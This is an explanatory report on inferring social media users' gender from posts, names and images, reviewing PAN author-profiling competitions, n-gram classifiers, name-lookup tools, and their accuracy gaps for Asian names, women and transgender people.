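# Inferring the Gender of Social Media Users from Text and Profile Images: Methods, Accuracy and Privacy Harms

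## What gender inference is and how it is scored

Gender inference means predicting whether a person is a man or a woman from other information about them. On social media, the input is whatever an account shows, including posts, a display name, a short biography, a profile picture and shared photographs. The output is nearly always "male" or "female". Most systems first compute a probability, such as 0.83 that the user is female, and convert it to a label with a cut-off at 0.5. Computational linguists treat the task as a form of author profiling, which means predicting a writer's traits, such as gender or age, from what they have written or posted. Privacy researchers tend to call it attribute inference, which means working out a personal fact that someone did not state from other data about them.

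Gender has been the easiest to infer of the traits researchers have tried. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, reviewed 91 studies that predicted users' gender, age, race or ethnicity. Of these, 71 predicted gender, and 53 of those reported accuracy, the share of users whose label the system got right. Accuracy averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. Differences in method explain only part of that range, because the studies also drew on different users and took their correct labels from different sources. A figure like 0.83 therefore means little on its own.

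### Who wants to know

Advertisers are the obvious customers for gender inference. In *Gender targeting for promoted products* (2012), Twitter announced that any marketer could now aim ads at men or at women. It inferred gender from users' activity rather than asking them, using signals that it said were reliable, and it acknowledged that some users do not identify by gender. Its successor, X, still sells the option. In the example in X's *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, an advertiser picks the United States, men, and 18 and over, and only users who meet all three conditions see the ad. Google is more careful in *About demographic targeting*, where it says advertisers can reach people who are "likely to be" of a given gender.

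Social scientists who track opinion or illness through social media posts want the same information to correct their samples, because the people who post on a platform are not representative of the population. Cesare and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 64.2% of Twitter users gave a first name, and that about 71.8% of those users were male. If half the population of interest is women, the standard correction is to count each woman in such a sample about 1.8 times and each man about 0.7 times. This requires a gender for every user, which Twitter did not supply. For this purpose, researchers can tolerate mistakes about individuals as long as the totals are about right.

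In forensic investigations, a single wrong guess about who wrote a text can point to the wrong person. PAN, a yearly series of competitions in digital text forensics that supplies much of the evidence in this field, has justified its author-profiling tasks partly by the example of an investigator who wants to know what sort of person wrote an anonymous harassing message. In *Recent Trends in Digital Text Forensics and its Evaluation*, Gollub, Potthast and colleagues (2013) mention checking a suspect against a profile drawn from the text alone.

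### Sex, gender and the label

"Gender" can mean several things that usually coincide. Sex refers to bodily characteristics, which officials normally record at birth. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Self-declared gender is what the person states in a survey, a form or a biography. Perceived gender is what another person or a machine infers from a name, a picture or a text. A transgender woman whose birth certificate lists her as male may declare herself female on one site and leave the field blank on another, and strangers who see her photograph may disagree about her gender. The advertising industry also recognises the distinction. Google's *Transgender identification in personalized advertising* covers both people whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth and people who do not identify as simply male or female.

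A classifier has no direct access to any of this. It learns to reproduce the gender label that somebody recorded for each user in a dataset, so what it can learn depends on how that person chose the label. The PAN datasets illustrate both main labelling methods.

Some gender labels come from the users themselves. In *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*, Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015) used labels from Twitter users who reported their own gender and age while taking an online personality test. A classifier trained on self-declared gender learns which writing habits go with each declaration. People can declare a gender falsely or as a joke.

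For other datasets annotators decided. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2014), in *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014*, looked for public LinkedIn profiles that linked to a personal blog or Twitter account, estimated the owner's age from the date of a degree, and then identified gender from the photograph and the name. Two annotators worked independently and a third settled disagreements. Where the gender was unclear, they dropped the user. The labels that come out of this are perceived gender, and only for people whom strangers find easy to read. (The same competition also had a set of hotel reviews, and there the organisers took gender from the reviewers' own TripAdvisor profiles, so one year's task mixed the two kinds of label.)

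In both cases there were two possible answers. A rare exception is a PAN (2019) dataset of celebrities' tweets, in which gender can be male, female or nonbinary.

### Training, testing and counting errors

To build and test a classifier, researchers split the labelled users into a training set and a test set. They adjust the system until its predictions fit the training labels, then have it predict the test labels, which were withheld from it. Without this split, a system could score perfectly by memorising its examples.

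Since 2013, PAN's author-profiling teams have submitted their software, whereas in most competitions participants download the test data, run their own software and submit the answers. Gollub and colleagues describe how the organisers copy each team's virtual machine, disconnect it from the network, load the confidential test data, run the program and then restore the machine to its earlier state. Teams therefore cannot see the test users, and the organisers can rerun old programs on new data.

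In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 test users, of whom 280 are women and 720 are men, close to the mix among the named Twitter users above.

| | Predicted female | Predicted male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label female** | 168 | 112 | 280 |
| **Label male** | 72 | 648 | 720 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all users classified correctly, here (168 + 648) / 1,000, or 81.6%. The majority-class baseline, which *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019* (Rangel and Rosso, 2019) defines as always predicting the more common class in the training set, would label all 1,000 users male and be right for 72.0% of them. The classifier is 9.6 percentage points more accurate than this baseline.

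Precision and recall show where the errors fall. Precision for women asks how many of the users whom the system called female have that label: 168 of 240, or 0.70. Recall for women asks how many of the labelled women the system found: 168 of 280, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

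which stays low if either one is low. For women it comes to 0.65. For men, precision is 648/760 = 0.85, recall is 648/720 = 0.90, and F1 is 0.88. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the two classes, 0.76, and each class counts equally in it however few members it has. The program that always answers "male" gets an F1 of 0.84 for men and zero for women, hence a macro-F1 of 0.42, and the weakness that its 72% accuracy concealed is now plain.

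Cesare and colleagues make the same complaint about the literature they reviewed. Accuracy was the most common measure, but a classifier can reach high accuracy by learning to recognise the larger group, so they ask researchers to report precision, recall or F1 as well. Nine of the gender studies gave no performance figure. The problem with accuracy mostly goes away on a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, where the baseline is 50% and accuracy and macro-F1 tend to be close. PAN can therefore rank teams by accuracy alone, but its scores apply to a population with a base rate (the actual share of women or men in a group) of one half, which few real audiences have.

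Coverage is the share of users for whom a system returns any answer. If a system that looks up first names in a list is right nine times out of ten, but only 64.2% of users give a first name, it labels about 58% of all users correctly and returns no answer for more than a third. One paper could correctly report its accuracy as 90% and another as 58%, depending on whether they count the users without an answer. A system that returns probabilities can also be set to give no answer when the probability is close to 0.5, which lowers coverage but usually raises accuracy on the remaining users.

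Small test sets also make accuracy scores noisy. The Dutch part of PAN 2015 had 32 test users, so each user accounted for about three points of a team's accuracy, and a score of 90% on a set that size has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

### The PAN tasks, 2013 to 2018

A shared task is a competition in which every team gets the same data and scoring rule, which makes the results easier to compare than those of separate studies. PAN had run such competitions on plagiarism since 2009 and added author profiling in 2013.

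| Year | Task | Languages | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gender and age from social media posts | English, Spanish | 21 |
| 2014 | Gender and age in social media, blogs, tweets and hotel reviews | English, Spanish | 10 |
| 2015 | Gender, age and personality from tweets | English, Spanish, Italian, Dutch | 22 |
| 2016 | Gender and age, with training on tweets and testing on other kinds of text | English, Spanish, Dutch | 22 |
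| 2017 | Gender and regional variety of the language, from tweets | Arabic, English, Portuguese, Spanish | 22 |
| 2018 | Gender from tweets and images | Arabic, English, Spanish | 23 |

For the first edition, Gollub and colleagues collected posts from public sites that showed the author's gender and age, yielding 236,600 English training authors and 25,440 English test authors. They kept people who had written almost nothing, reasoning that some real users write that little. The best gender accuracy was only 59.2% in English and 64.7% in Spanish, against a baseline of 50%. Two teams scored exactly 50% in both languages, the score a program gets on a balanced set by giving everyone the same answer.

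By 2018 the best teams scored above 80%. Methods had improved, but every user now came with a hundred tweets, whereas a 2013 author might have contributed a single post. Comparing the headline scores can't separate the two effects.

The 2016 edition made the task harder by testing systems on a different kind of writing from the one they were trained on. In *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) report reusing Twitter accounts that annotators had labelled in 2014 as training data, and testing on blogs in English and Spanish and on student reviews in Dutch. In a preliminary round on English social media posts, most systems predicted gender less accurately than a random baseline.

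After 2018 the competition moved to other traits. In 2019 teams had to tell bots from humans and then give the gender of the humans. By 2020 the author-profiling task was to identify Twitter users who spread fake news (PAN, *Profiling Fake News Spreaders on Twitter 2020*, 2020). A separate task on celebrities still included gender for a while.

### The PAN 2018 corpus

The 2018 dataset matters most in this report because researchers can use it to compare text, images and the two together on the same people. It covers 12,600 Twitter users who write in Arabic, English or Spanish, with 100 tweets and 10 images each. Within each language, half the users are women and half are men. About 7,500 users were for training, and the test set had 1,000 who write in Arabic, 1,900 in English and 2,200 in Spanish.

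In *Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018*, Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2018) reused the 2017 corpus, keeping all users who still had an account and had shared at least ten images, along with their gender labels. For 2017, too, the organisers appear to have assigned gender from first names and profiles without asking the users, so these labels would record perceived gender. When Rangel and Rosso took human users from earlier editions for the 2019 task, they checked the annotation by hand again.

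The organisers used pictures that users had shared in their timelines and did not supply profile pictures, so an image does not necessarily show the user's face. It may instead show a friend, a meal, a football match or a page of text, and a face in it may belong to someone of another gender.

Each team could submit up to three predictions per user, one from the text, one from the images and one from both. The format set out in PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018) permits only "male" or "female", with no field for a probability or "don't know". All 23 teams used the text and 12 also used the images. The organisers computed accuracy for each language, using the combined prediction where a team had one and the text prediction otherwise, and ranked teams by the unweighted average of the three accuracies. Each Arabic user therefore counted 2.2 times as much as each Spanish user. The winning team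 averaged 81.98%.

For comparison, the organisers ran two simple systems of their own. One counted how often each user wrote each of the 5,000 most common words in the training set. The other used only summary statistics of the red, green and blue pixel values in the pictures.

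## Classifying users by words, character sequences and names

In the 2018 PAN competition, a word-counting baseline correctly labeled the gender of 74.11% of the 1,900 test users who wrote in English. The best text system labeled 82.21% correctly. It also relied on counts, with no model of grammar or meaning, but it counted more kinds of text features and weighted the counts, which presumably explains most of its advantage. Methods of this type dominated gender inference from text until neural models such as BERT arrived, and researchers still use them as baselines.

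### From tweets to weighted counts

A program first cleans the text and splits it into tokens, which are roughly words. *Gender Identification in Twitter using N-grams and LSA* (2018) describes how a University of Ottawa team did this for the best text system of PAN 2018. The team joined each user's 100 tweets into one lowercase string, with a marker after each tweet. It shortened any run of three or more identical characters to three, so that "soooooo" and "sooooooooo" became the same token. It also replaced every web address with one placeholder and every mention of another user with a second one, since most individual addresses and usernames are too rare to help a classifier.

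The program then counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The word 2-grams of "my new kitten" are "my new" and "new kitten". For characters, *CHiPS* (2026), a paper on identifying the authors of Romanian texts, gives the example of the string "stil". It contains the 2-grams "st", "ti" and "il", the 3-grams "sti" and "til", and the 4-gram "stil". (That paper's lightweight new method scored about 0.92, and the standard character n-gram baseline scored a perfect 1.0 on the same texts.)

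Character n-grams are simple features that capture a lot of information. The sequence "lov" covers "love", "lovely", "loving" and most misspellings of them. In Spanish, a woman writes "estoy cansada" for "I am tired" and a man writes "estoy cansado", so a short sequence at the end of a word can directly indicate the writer's gender. Character n-grams also capture emoticons that a simple tokeniser discards as punctuation, and they work in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

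Raw counts are a poor measure of what matters, because everyone writes "the" and hardly anyone writes "kitten". TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this. In the version that most of these systems use, the weight of n-gram *t* for user *u* is

$$x_{t,u} = \bigl(1 + \ln \mathrm{tf}_{t,u}\bigr) \times \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t},$$

where tf is the number of times the user wrote the n-gram, N is the number of users in the training set and df is the number of those users who wrote it at least once. If the user never wrote it, the weight is zero.

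Suppose the training set has 3,000 users, as the English part of PAN 2018 did. If all 3,000 wrote "the", its weight is ln(1) = 0 for everyone, so it has no effect. If 60 of them wrote "kitten", the second factor is ln(3,000/60) = 3.91. A user who wrote it three times gets a weight of 2.10 × 3.91 = 8.2, and one who wrote it thirty times gets 17.2, about twice the weight for ten times as many uses. The usual software also adds small constants to the formula and then rescales each user's weights to a common length. TF-IDF measures how distinctive a word is of a user without taking gender into account, and the classifier then learns which distinctive words go with which label.

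### Adding up the evidence

Naive Bayes is the simplest way to classify users by words and character sequences, and it can be worked by hand with figures from the best-known early study of the problem, *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011). The paper lists the features most informative about gender in a large collection of Twitter users, 55% of whom were women. Women made up 85.6% of the users who had written the heart emoticon, "<3", and 31.7% of those whose tweets contained the character sequence "Googl".

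What should a program predict for a user who has written both? It is easiest to work in odds, the probability of "female" divided by the probability of "male". Before any evidence the odds are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. For heart users they are 0.856/0.144 = 5.94, so the heart multiplies the odds by 5.94/1.22 = 4.86. For "Googl" users they are 0.317/0.683 = 0.46, so that sequence multiplies the odds by 0.38. Naive Bayes applies both multipliers to the starting odds:

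$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{both})}{P(M \mid \text{both})} = 1.22 \times 4.86 \times 0.38 \approx 2.26,$$

and odds of 2.26 correspond to a probability of 2.26/3.26, or about 0.69. The program answers "female", with much less confidence than the heart alone would have justified.

This multiplication is valid only if the two features are independent given gender. Women who write hearts must be as likely as other women to write "Googl", and the same must hold among men. Real language often breaks this assumption. The list that Burger and colleagues published also contains the sequence "Goog", with 31.8% women. Anyone who has written "Googl" has also written "Goog", so the second sequence adds no information, but naive Bayes still multiplies the odds by 0.38 again. The odds fall to 0.86, the probability that the user is a woman falls to 0.46, and the prediction changes to "male" because the program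 has counted one word twice.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Any classifier of that form is linear:

$$s_u = b + \sum_t w_t\, x_{t,u},$$

where *w* is the weight the classifier attaches to each n-gram and *b* is a constant. If the score is positive, the prediction is "female". Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, by looking at one feature at a time. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) set all the weights together, so that "Goog" and "Googl" have to share the credit for one word.

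Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s_u})$, and picks the weights that make the training labels as probable as possible. The SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between labelled women and labelled men. With $y_u$ equal to +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_u \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_u s_u\bigr).$$

The sum penalises users who fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets the balance between the two. The weights need to be kept small because there are usually far more n-grams than users. Burger and colleagues had 15.6 million distinct features and about 147,000 training users. With so many features, a classifier can nearly always find some combination that fits the training labels, even if only by coincidence.

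In an early trial on single words, Burger and colleagues got 67.0% accuracy from naive Bayes and 71.8% from a linear SVM. They then chose Balanced Winnow2, another linear method, which goes through the training users one at a time and multiplies weights up or down when it makes a mistake. It reached 74.0% in under seven minutes, while the SVM took more than fifteen hours. Each feature recorded only whether a user had ever written a given n-gram, since counting repetitions made no appreciable difference.

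### What Twitter users gave away in 2011

Twitter had no gender field, so Burger and colleagues needed another source of labels. Many users linked to a blog from their profile, and several blog sites made their members choose a gender from a menu. A program followed the links and collected the answers, giving about 184,000 Twitter users with self-declared gender. To check the labels, the team read the Twitter descriptions of 1,000 of these users and found 150 with an obvious clue to gender, such as "mother to 3 boys". Of those, 136 had also stated a gender on their blog, and it matched the clue in every case. This supports the labels for users who mention their gender on Twitter, but it is weaker evidence for the other 85%. Burger and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who misstates their gender may do so in both places.

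The team trained a separate classifier on each kind of information an account shows.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always answer "female") | 54.9% |
| One tweet, chosen at random | 67.8% |
| Profile description | 71.2% |
| All tweets (22 per user on average) | 75.5% |
| Screen name, such as "jsmith92" | 77.1% |
| All tweets and screen name | 81.4% |
| All tweets, screen name and description | 84.3% |
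| Full name | 89.1% |
| All four fields | 92.0% |

These figures come from the development set, the group of users the team used to tune its settings. On the held-out test set, accuracy was 66.5% using one tweet, 74.5% using all tweets and 91.8% using all fields, so tuning had inflated the results only slightly.

The full name alone predicted gender more accurately than the other three fields combined, and adding those fields raised accuracy by only 2.9 points, to 92%. These figures include users who left the name field blank. Two systems that report 92% and 75% accuracy on Twitter accounts may therefore differ mainly in whether they had access to the full name.

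Only five of the thousand most informative features from the tweets pointed towards men, including "Googl". Those pointing towards women included fragments of "love" and "haha", exclamation marks, smileys and "my". A classifier of this kind therefore identifies men mostly by the absence of features associated with women.

Burger and colleagues also tested people on the same task. For each user, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw all the tweets and said whether the writer was male or female. Of the 91,900 answers from 794 workers, 60.4% were right, not much above the 54.9% for always answering "female". A majority vote of the five workers reached 65.7%, and a statistical method that gave more weight to reliable workers reached 67.3%. The classifier reached 75.5%, and fewer than 5% of the 130 workers who judged at least a hundred users beat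 it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers. Some may have rushed for the money, and the most prolific did worse than average. About a third of the users wrote mainly in languages other than English, which may have confused many workers. The comparison also tested only what workers could infer from reading tweets. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap, since a majority vote should have cancelled much of the carelessness but still fell ten points short.

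### More text, higher scores

Accuracy in Burger's study rose with the number of tweets available from each user, as it did in other studies that used n-grams and linear classifiers.

In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012), Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen predicted gender with 88.0% accuracy, using a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words, emoticons and punctuation marks in a collection of about 9 million tweets by 14,000 users. *PANDORA Talks* (2020) describes a logistic regression that was 89.9% accurate. It was trained on TF-IDF word n-grams from more than 30 million comments by 24,954 Reddit users, half of them women, who showed their gender in a tag beside their username.

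| Study | Text per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | 1 tweet | 67.8% |
| Burger and colleagues | about 22 tweets | 75.5% |
| PAN 2018, best English text system | 100 tweets | 82.2% |
| *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* | about 640 tweets | 88.0% |
| *PANDORA Talks* | about 1,200 comments | 89.9% |

The studies differ in their users, labels and years as well as in the amount of text, so the table can't isolate the effect of length. I still expect length to account for a large part of the rise, because Burger and colleagues found a similar rise within a single dataset.

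*PANDORA Talks* also reports that, on a second group of about 3,000 Reddit users, the classifier mislabelled 8.1% of the men and 14.4% of the women, even though the training data had equal numbers of each.

### The PAN winners

*N-GrAM* (Basile, Dwyer and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that beat 21 others at PAN 2017. It used almost the same method as the one above: word 1- and 2-grams, character 3- to 5-grams, TF-IDF with the logarithm of the count, and a linear SVM. The team used the same settings for all four languages and for predicting both gender and regional variety. They reported that the most useful setting was to ignore any n-gram that only one author had used.

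The system's accuracy on gender averaged 82.53%, with 80.06% in Arabic, 82.33% in English, 83.21% in Spanish and 84.50% in Portuguese. The runner-up was 0.29 percentage points behind, and the organisers' baseline averaged 73.25%.

The paper lists many attempted improvements that failed. Marking each word's part of speech (such as noun or verb) lowered English gender accuracy from 82.6% to 81.8%. Emoji counts, lists of place names and popular accounts added nothing to the n-grams, which already captured the same information. FastText, a simple neural classifier from Facebook, reached 64% when trained on whole authors. Another method labelled each word "male" or "female" using the Bamman collection's published word counts, then classified users by the majority of words in their tweets. It reached 71.2%, a respectable result without any training on PAN's users.

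Men used "league" and "chelsea" more, and women used "kitten", "mom", "sister", "chocolate" and several emoji more. A classifier using only words that begin with a capital letter scored 80.2%, almost as much as the 81.6% for the full text, whereas one using only lower-case words scored 77.6%. Capitalised words include names of people, teams and programmes, which suggests the full-text classifier relied heavily on topics. Using only the usernames a person mentioned gave 66.1%, but removing them from the full text lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

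Classifiers that rely on words can lose accuracy on tweets from a different year because topics change. When the team trained on the English tweets from PAN 2017 and tested on those from PAN 2016, accuracy fell to 70%. In the opposite direction it was 75.4%, compared with about 82% within one year. Adding the 2016 users to the 2017 training data made the system worse. Its most useful features included "cruz", "pbsnewshour" and the hashtag "#iconnecthearts", and the team doubted that such features would carry over. An emoji-only model was less accurate but transferred across languages better than one might expect. Trained on English, Portuguese and Arabic, it reached 67% accuracy on Spanish users without relying on any shared words.

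The Ottawa team of 2018 took over the same n-grams and added word 3-grams for English. It then applied latent semantic analysis (LSA), a mathematical technique that compresses the table of users and n-grams. In that table X, each row is a user and each column an n-gram, and LSA replaces it with the closest approximation of a chosen rank *k*,

$$X \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}.$$

Each user then has *k* numbers instead of many thousands of weights, and n-grams that the same people tend to use affect those numbers in similar ways. With *k* = 300, this reduction raised English accuracy by about one point. The team did not use it for Spanish or Arabic.

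The scores were 82.21% in English, 82.00% in Spanish and 80.90% in Arabic, an average of 81.70%. The team did not use the pictures but still came second overall, 0.28 points behind a winner that did.

The Ottawa team also tested the idea that men swear more. Counts of 2,648 offensive expressions from a dictionary predicted gender with about 66% accuracy on their own. Adding them to the n-grams did not improve accuracy, presumably because the n-grams already included the swear words. In cross-validation, the team split the training users into ten parts and tested on each in turn. Scores varied so much between parts that the team warned against treating any single test score as definitive.

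A year later, the overall winner in PAN's *Bots and Gender Profiling 2019* correctly identified the gender of 83.56% of the English-writing humans. The top systems in three consecutive editions thus scored 82% to 84% in English, with about a hundred tweets per user. That looks like a ceiling for counting words in a hundred tweets, though the scores may also have been stable partly because users were reused between editions.

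### Looking up first names

Since full names were the best single field in Burger's study, a program can skip the tweets and use only the name. Name-based tools keep a table of first names with the number of women and men who bear each one, drawn from birth records, censuses or social network profiles. The answer for a new person is the share in the table:

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{\text{women with that name}}{\text{everyone with that name}}.$$

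Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, point out that most of these tools are naive Bayes classifiers. Because the tools use only one feature, the name, the classifier's assumption that features are independent causes no problem. But if 77% of people called Leslie in the table are women, a tool that gives each name its more likely gender labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about 23% of them. More data would make the 77% estimate more precise but would not correct these errors. Researchers who only need a total for a group can do better by adding up the probabilities, so that 100 Leslies count as 77 women instead of 100.

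The tools differ mainly in their tables of names. The free Python library gender-guesser has about 45,000 names, which native speakers checked by hand. According to *The Legibility Gap* (2026), the library gives one of six answers: female, male, mostly female, mostly male, roughly equal, or unknown. Genderize.io, a popular web service, draws on social network profiles and returns a gender, a probability and the number of records behind it. NamSor also uses the surname, which helps with a name like Andrea, usually a woman's name in Germany and a man's in Italy.

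These tools need little enough computing power to run on very large numbers of accounts. Rao, Wang and Lerman (2025), in *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights*, inferred gender with a name-based classifier built from 36 name lists covering more than 150 countries. They analysed almost 10 million posts about abortion by 805,000 users of X. They included only users whose gender and US location they could infer, so the findings apply to people with recognisable names.

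Santamaría and Mihaljević's *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018) is still the most detailed comparison of the tools. They tested five tools on 5,779 authors of scientific publications whose gender people had determined from websites, pronouns and photographs. Errors in the last two columns include names for which a tool gave no answer.

| Tool | Names in table | No answer | Wrong when it answers | All errors, European names | All errors, Asian names |
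|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 1,877,787 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| NamSor | 1,300,000 | 8.9% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 34.6% |
| Genderize.io | 216,286 | 9.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 32.8% |
| NameAPI | 510,000 | 15.0% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 37.7% |
| gender-guesser | 45,376 | 20.1% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 51.7% |

The hand-checked list misclassified the fewest names but left the most unclassified. By contrast, Santamaría and Mihaljević found that Genderize.io, which uses data from social networks, assigned a gender even to words such as "with" and "I", because people type all sorts of things into name fields. They also found wrong answers with high confidence scores. For example, Gender API classified "Michal" as male with a reported accuracy of 97%, but the Michal in their data was a woman.

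### Names that defeat the tables

Asian names were the hardest for every tool in that test, and the newest audit, *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026), confirms this with better labels. It used 11,999 leading finishers of 2025 marathons, from 137 countries, whose self-declared gender appears in the race results. Most earlier tests used labels that people had inferred partly from names, which favours tools that also use names.

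NamSor got the gender of 4.8% of the runners wrong, Genderize.io 8.0% and Gender API 8.7%. For runners from Europe the error rates were 0.4%, 2.4% and 2.4%, and for runners from Asia 12.8%, 17.3% and 18.6%. NamSor's error rate for Chinese runners was 23.3%. They were 17% of the sample but accounted for about 478 of its 577 mistakes. Gender API also misclassified women more often than men, labelling 12.1% of the women as men and 4.7% of the men as women.

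The main reason is transliteration. Parents choose a Chinese name by its characters, some of which are used mostly for girls or mostly for boys. Many different characters have the same spelling in pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese in Latin letters, so most of the information about gender is lost. Many given names in Chinese and neighbouring languages also have no ending that marks gender the way a final "a" often does in Italian.

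*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured how much information about gender survives when Chinese names are written in pinyin. It used 10,000 pinyin names from records of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Always guessing the more common gender for each name, based on the true figures, would be right for only 79.7% of the people with these names. Genderize.io answered for 79.3% of the names and matched the more common gender for 70.4% of those. An R package that relies on US birth records recognised only 3.8% of the names. On the most ambiguous names, every tool scored between 50.9% and 52.0%, barely better than chance. The general language models tested left most of the names unlabelled.

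Two standard remedies, specifying a country and keeping only confident answers, help less than they seem to because they leave more names unclassified. When Pipal and colleagues specified that the names were Chinese, Genderize.io's accuracy on the names it classified rose by 3.3 percentage points, but its coverage fell from 79% to 50%. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only NamSor answers with a confidence of at least 90%, the share of wrong answers fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label, and these runners were disproportionately from Asia.

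Some researchers exclude hard-to-classify names from the start. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact*, a 2025 study of research teams, excluded every author with one of the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames, because Genderize.io handles their first names poorly, and described this as widely accepted practice. This avoids many errors, but it also removes many Chinese and Korean scientists from the study, and high accuracy on everyone else does not make up for that.

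The best tool also varies by population. Gender API led the 2018 test but came last among the marathon runners. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Genderize.io was right for 95% of 200 hand-checked Persian names and NamSor for 86%, although NamSor had done better on the marathon data. The two tools disagreed on 13.16% of the full set of Persian names, compared with 3.48% of English names. Agreement between tools is also weak evidence that they are right, since they tend to fail on the same names. *The Legibility Gap* used four tools to show that its findings did not depend on any one of them, which is sensible, but the name tables behind all four can lack the same Chinese characters.

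Errors are more common for women and transgender people. Lockhart and colleagues asked 19,924 people who had written social science articles for their gender and compared their answers with the predictions of four tools. Genderize.io was wrong for 4.6% overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It also misgendered 57% of transgender people, mostly because many of them were also non-binary, and a tool that labels people only as men or women is wrong about every non-binary person it labels.

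A reference table that is accurate for the general population can also be inaccurate for a particular group. Lockhart and colleagues cite the American Sociological Association, whose members are 56% women, while its section on sex and gender is 83% women. A table drawn from the whole membership would probably undercount women in that section.

### Names on social media accounts

The tests above used the real names of scientists and runners, but names on social media are messier. Burger and colleagues cite "King of Pittsburgh" as a possible entry in Twitter's full-name field, and a name lookup can't assign a gender to it. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) studied a question site for programmers, using a tool that infers gender from a user's name and country. The paper acknowledges that this assumes usernames resemble real names and people give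 their true location. A misleading username matters less for the paper's purpose, which was to estimate the gender that other users would perceive.

Character n-grams can be used to classify names that are missing from name lists. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) trained a logistic regression on the character n-grams of roughly 100,000 names given to American babies between 1880 and 2018. Because it works on spelling, it returns a probability for any first name, including those not in its training data. Burger and colleagues' classifier for screen names also used character n-grams, and its 77.1% accuracy shows how much of a first name can remain in a screen name like "jsmith92". The drawback is that such a classifier also assigns a probability to a screen name with no first name in it, such as "kingofpittsburgh", based on letter patterns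 it learned from other people's names.

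## Embeddings, recurrent networks and BERT

An n-gram classifier learns a separate weight for every word and letter sequence. If many women in its training set wrote "kitten", that does not help it classify a new user who writes "tabby". It also ignores word order beyond runs of two or three words. Neural networks remove both limits and have greatly improved results on most other language tasks, but in tests with about a hundred tweets per user they have performed little better than n-grams.

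### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 50 to 300 of them, that stands for a word. Word2vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013, learns the numbers by predicting which words occur near each other in a very large body of ordinary text. In its best-known version, the probability of finding word *c* near word *w* is

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)},$$

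where $v_w$ is the vector for *w* and $u_c$ is the vector for *c* as a neighbour. Training adjusts the numbers until words that really do occur together get high probabilities. "Kitten" and "tabby" both turn up near "vet" and "purring", so their vectors end up close together. A gender classifier that takes vectors as input will then treat the two words alike, even if no training user ever wrote "tabby".

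FastText, the Facebook tool that did poorly as a classifier at PAN 2017, also produces embeddings. It builds each word's vector from the vectors of its character n-grams, so a misspelling like "kittenn" still gets a sensible vector.

The simplest way to get from words to a user is to average the vectors of everything the user wrote, but this buries a few telling words under thousands of ordinary ones. A convolutional network avoids that by sliding a window of *h* words along the text. At each position *i*, a filter computes

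$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b),$$

where *x* holds the vectors of the words in the window, *w* and *b* are learned numbers and *f* is a simple function that sets negative values to zero. The network keeps only each filter's largest value over the whole text. A filter of this kind is a soft n-gram, since one that gives a high value for "my kitten" gives nearly as high a value for "my tabby".

### Recurrent networks

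"My husband forgot our anniversary" and "I am a terrible husband, I forgot our anniversary" share most of their words but suggest writers of different genders. A recurrent network can in principle pick this up because it reads words in order and updates a running summary after each one. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, the summary after word *t* is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, \tilde h_t,$$

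where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate summary that includes the new word and $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 preserves the old summary and a gate near 1 replaces it. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older and slightly more complicated relative. Bidirectional versions read the text in both directions.

The last summary tends to lose information from early in a long text, so most systems add attention. Attention takes a weighted average of the summaries at every position, with weights that add up to one.

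### Neural text systems at PAN 2018

*Text and Image Synergy with Feature Cross Technique for Gender Identification* (Takahashi, Tahara and colleagues, 2018) describes the best recurrent network at PAN 2018. On text alone, the network trailed the Ottawa team's n-gram SVM by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points in every language, but Takahashi's team won the competition overall after adding images.

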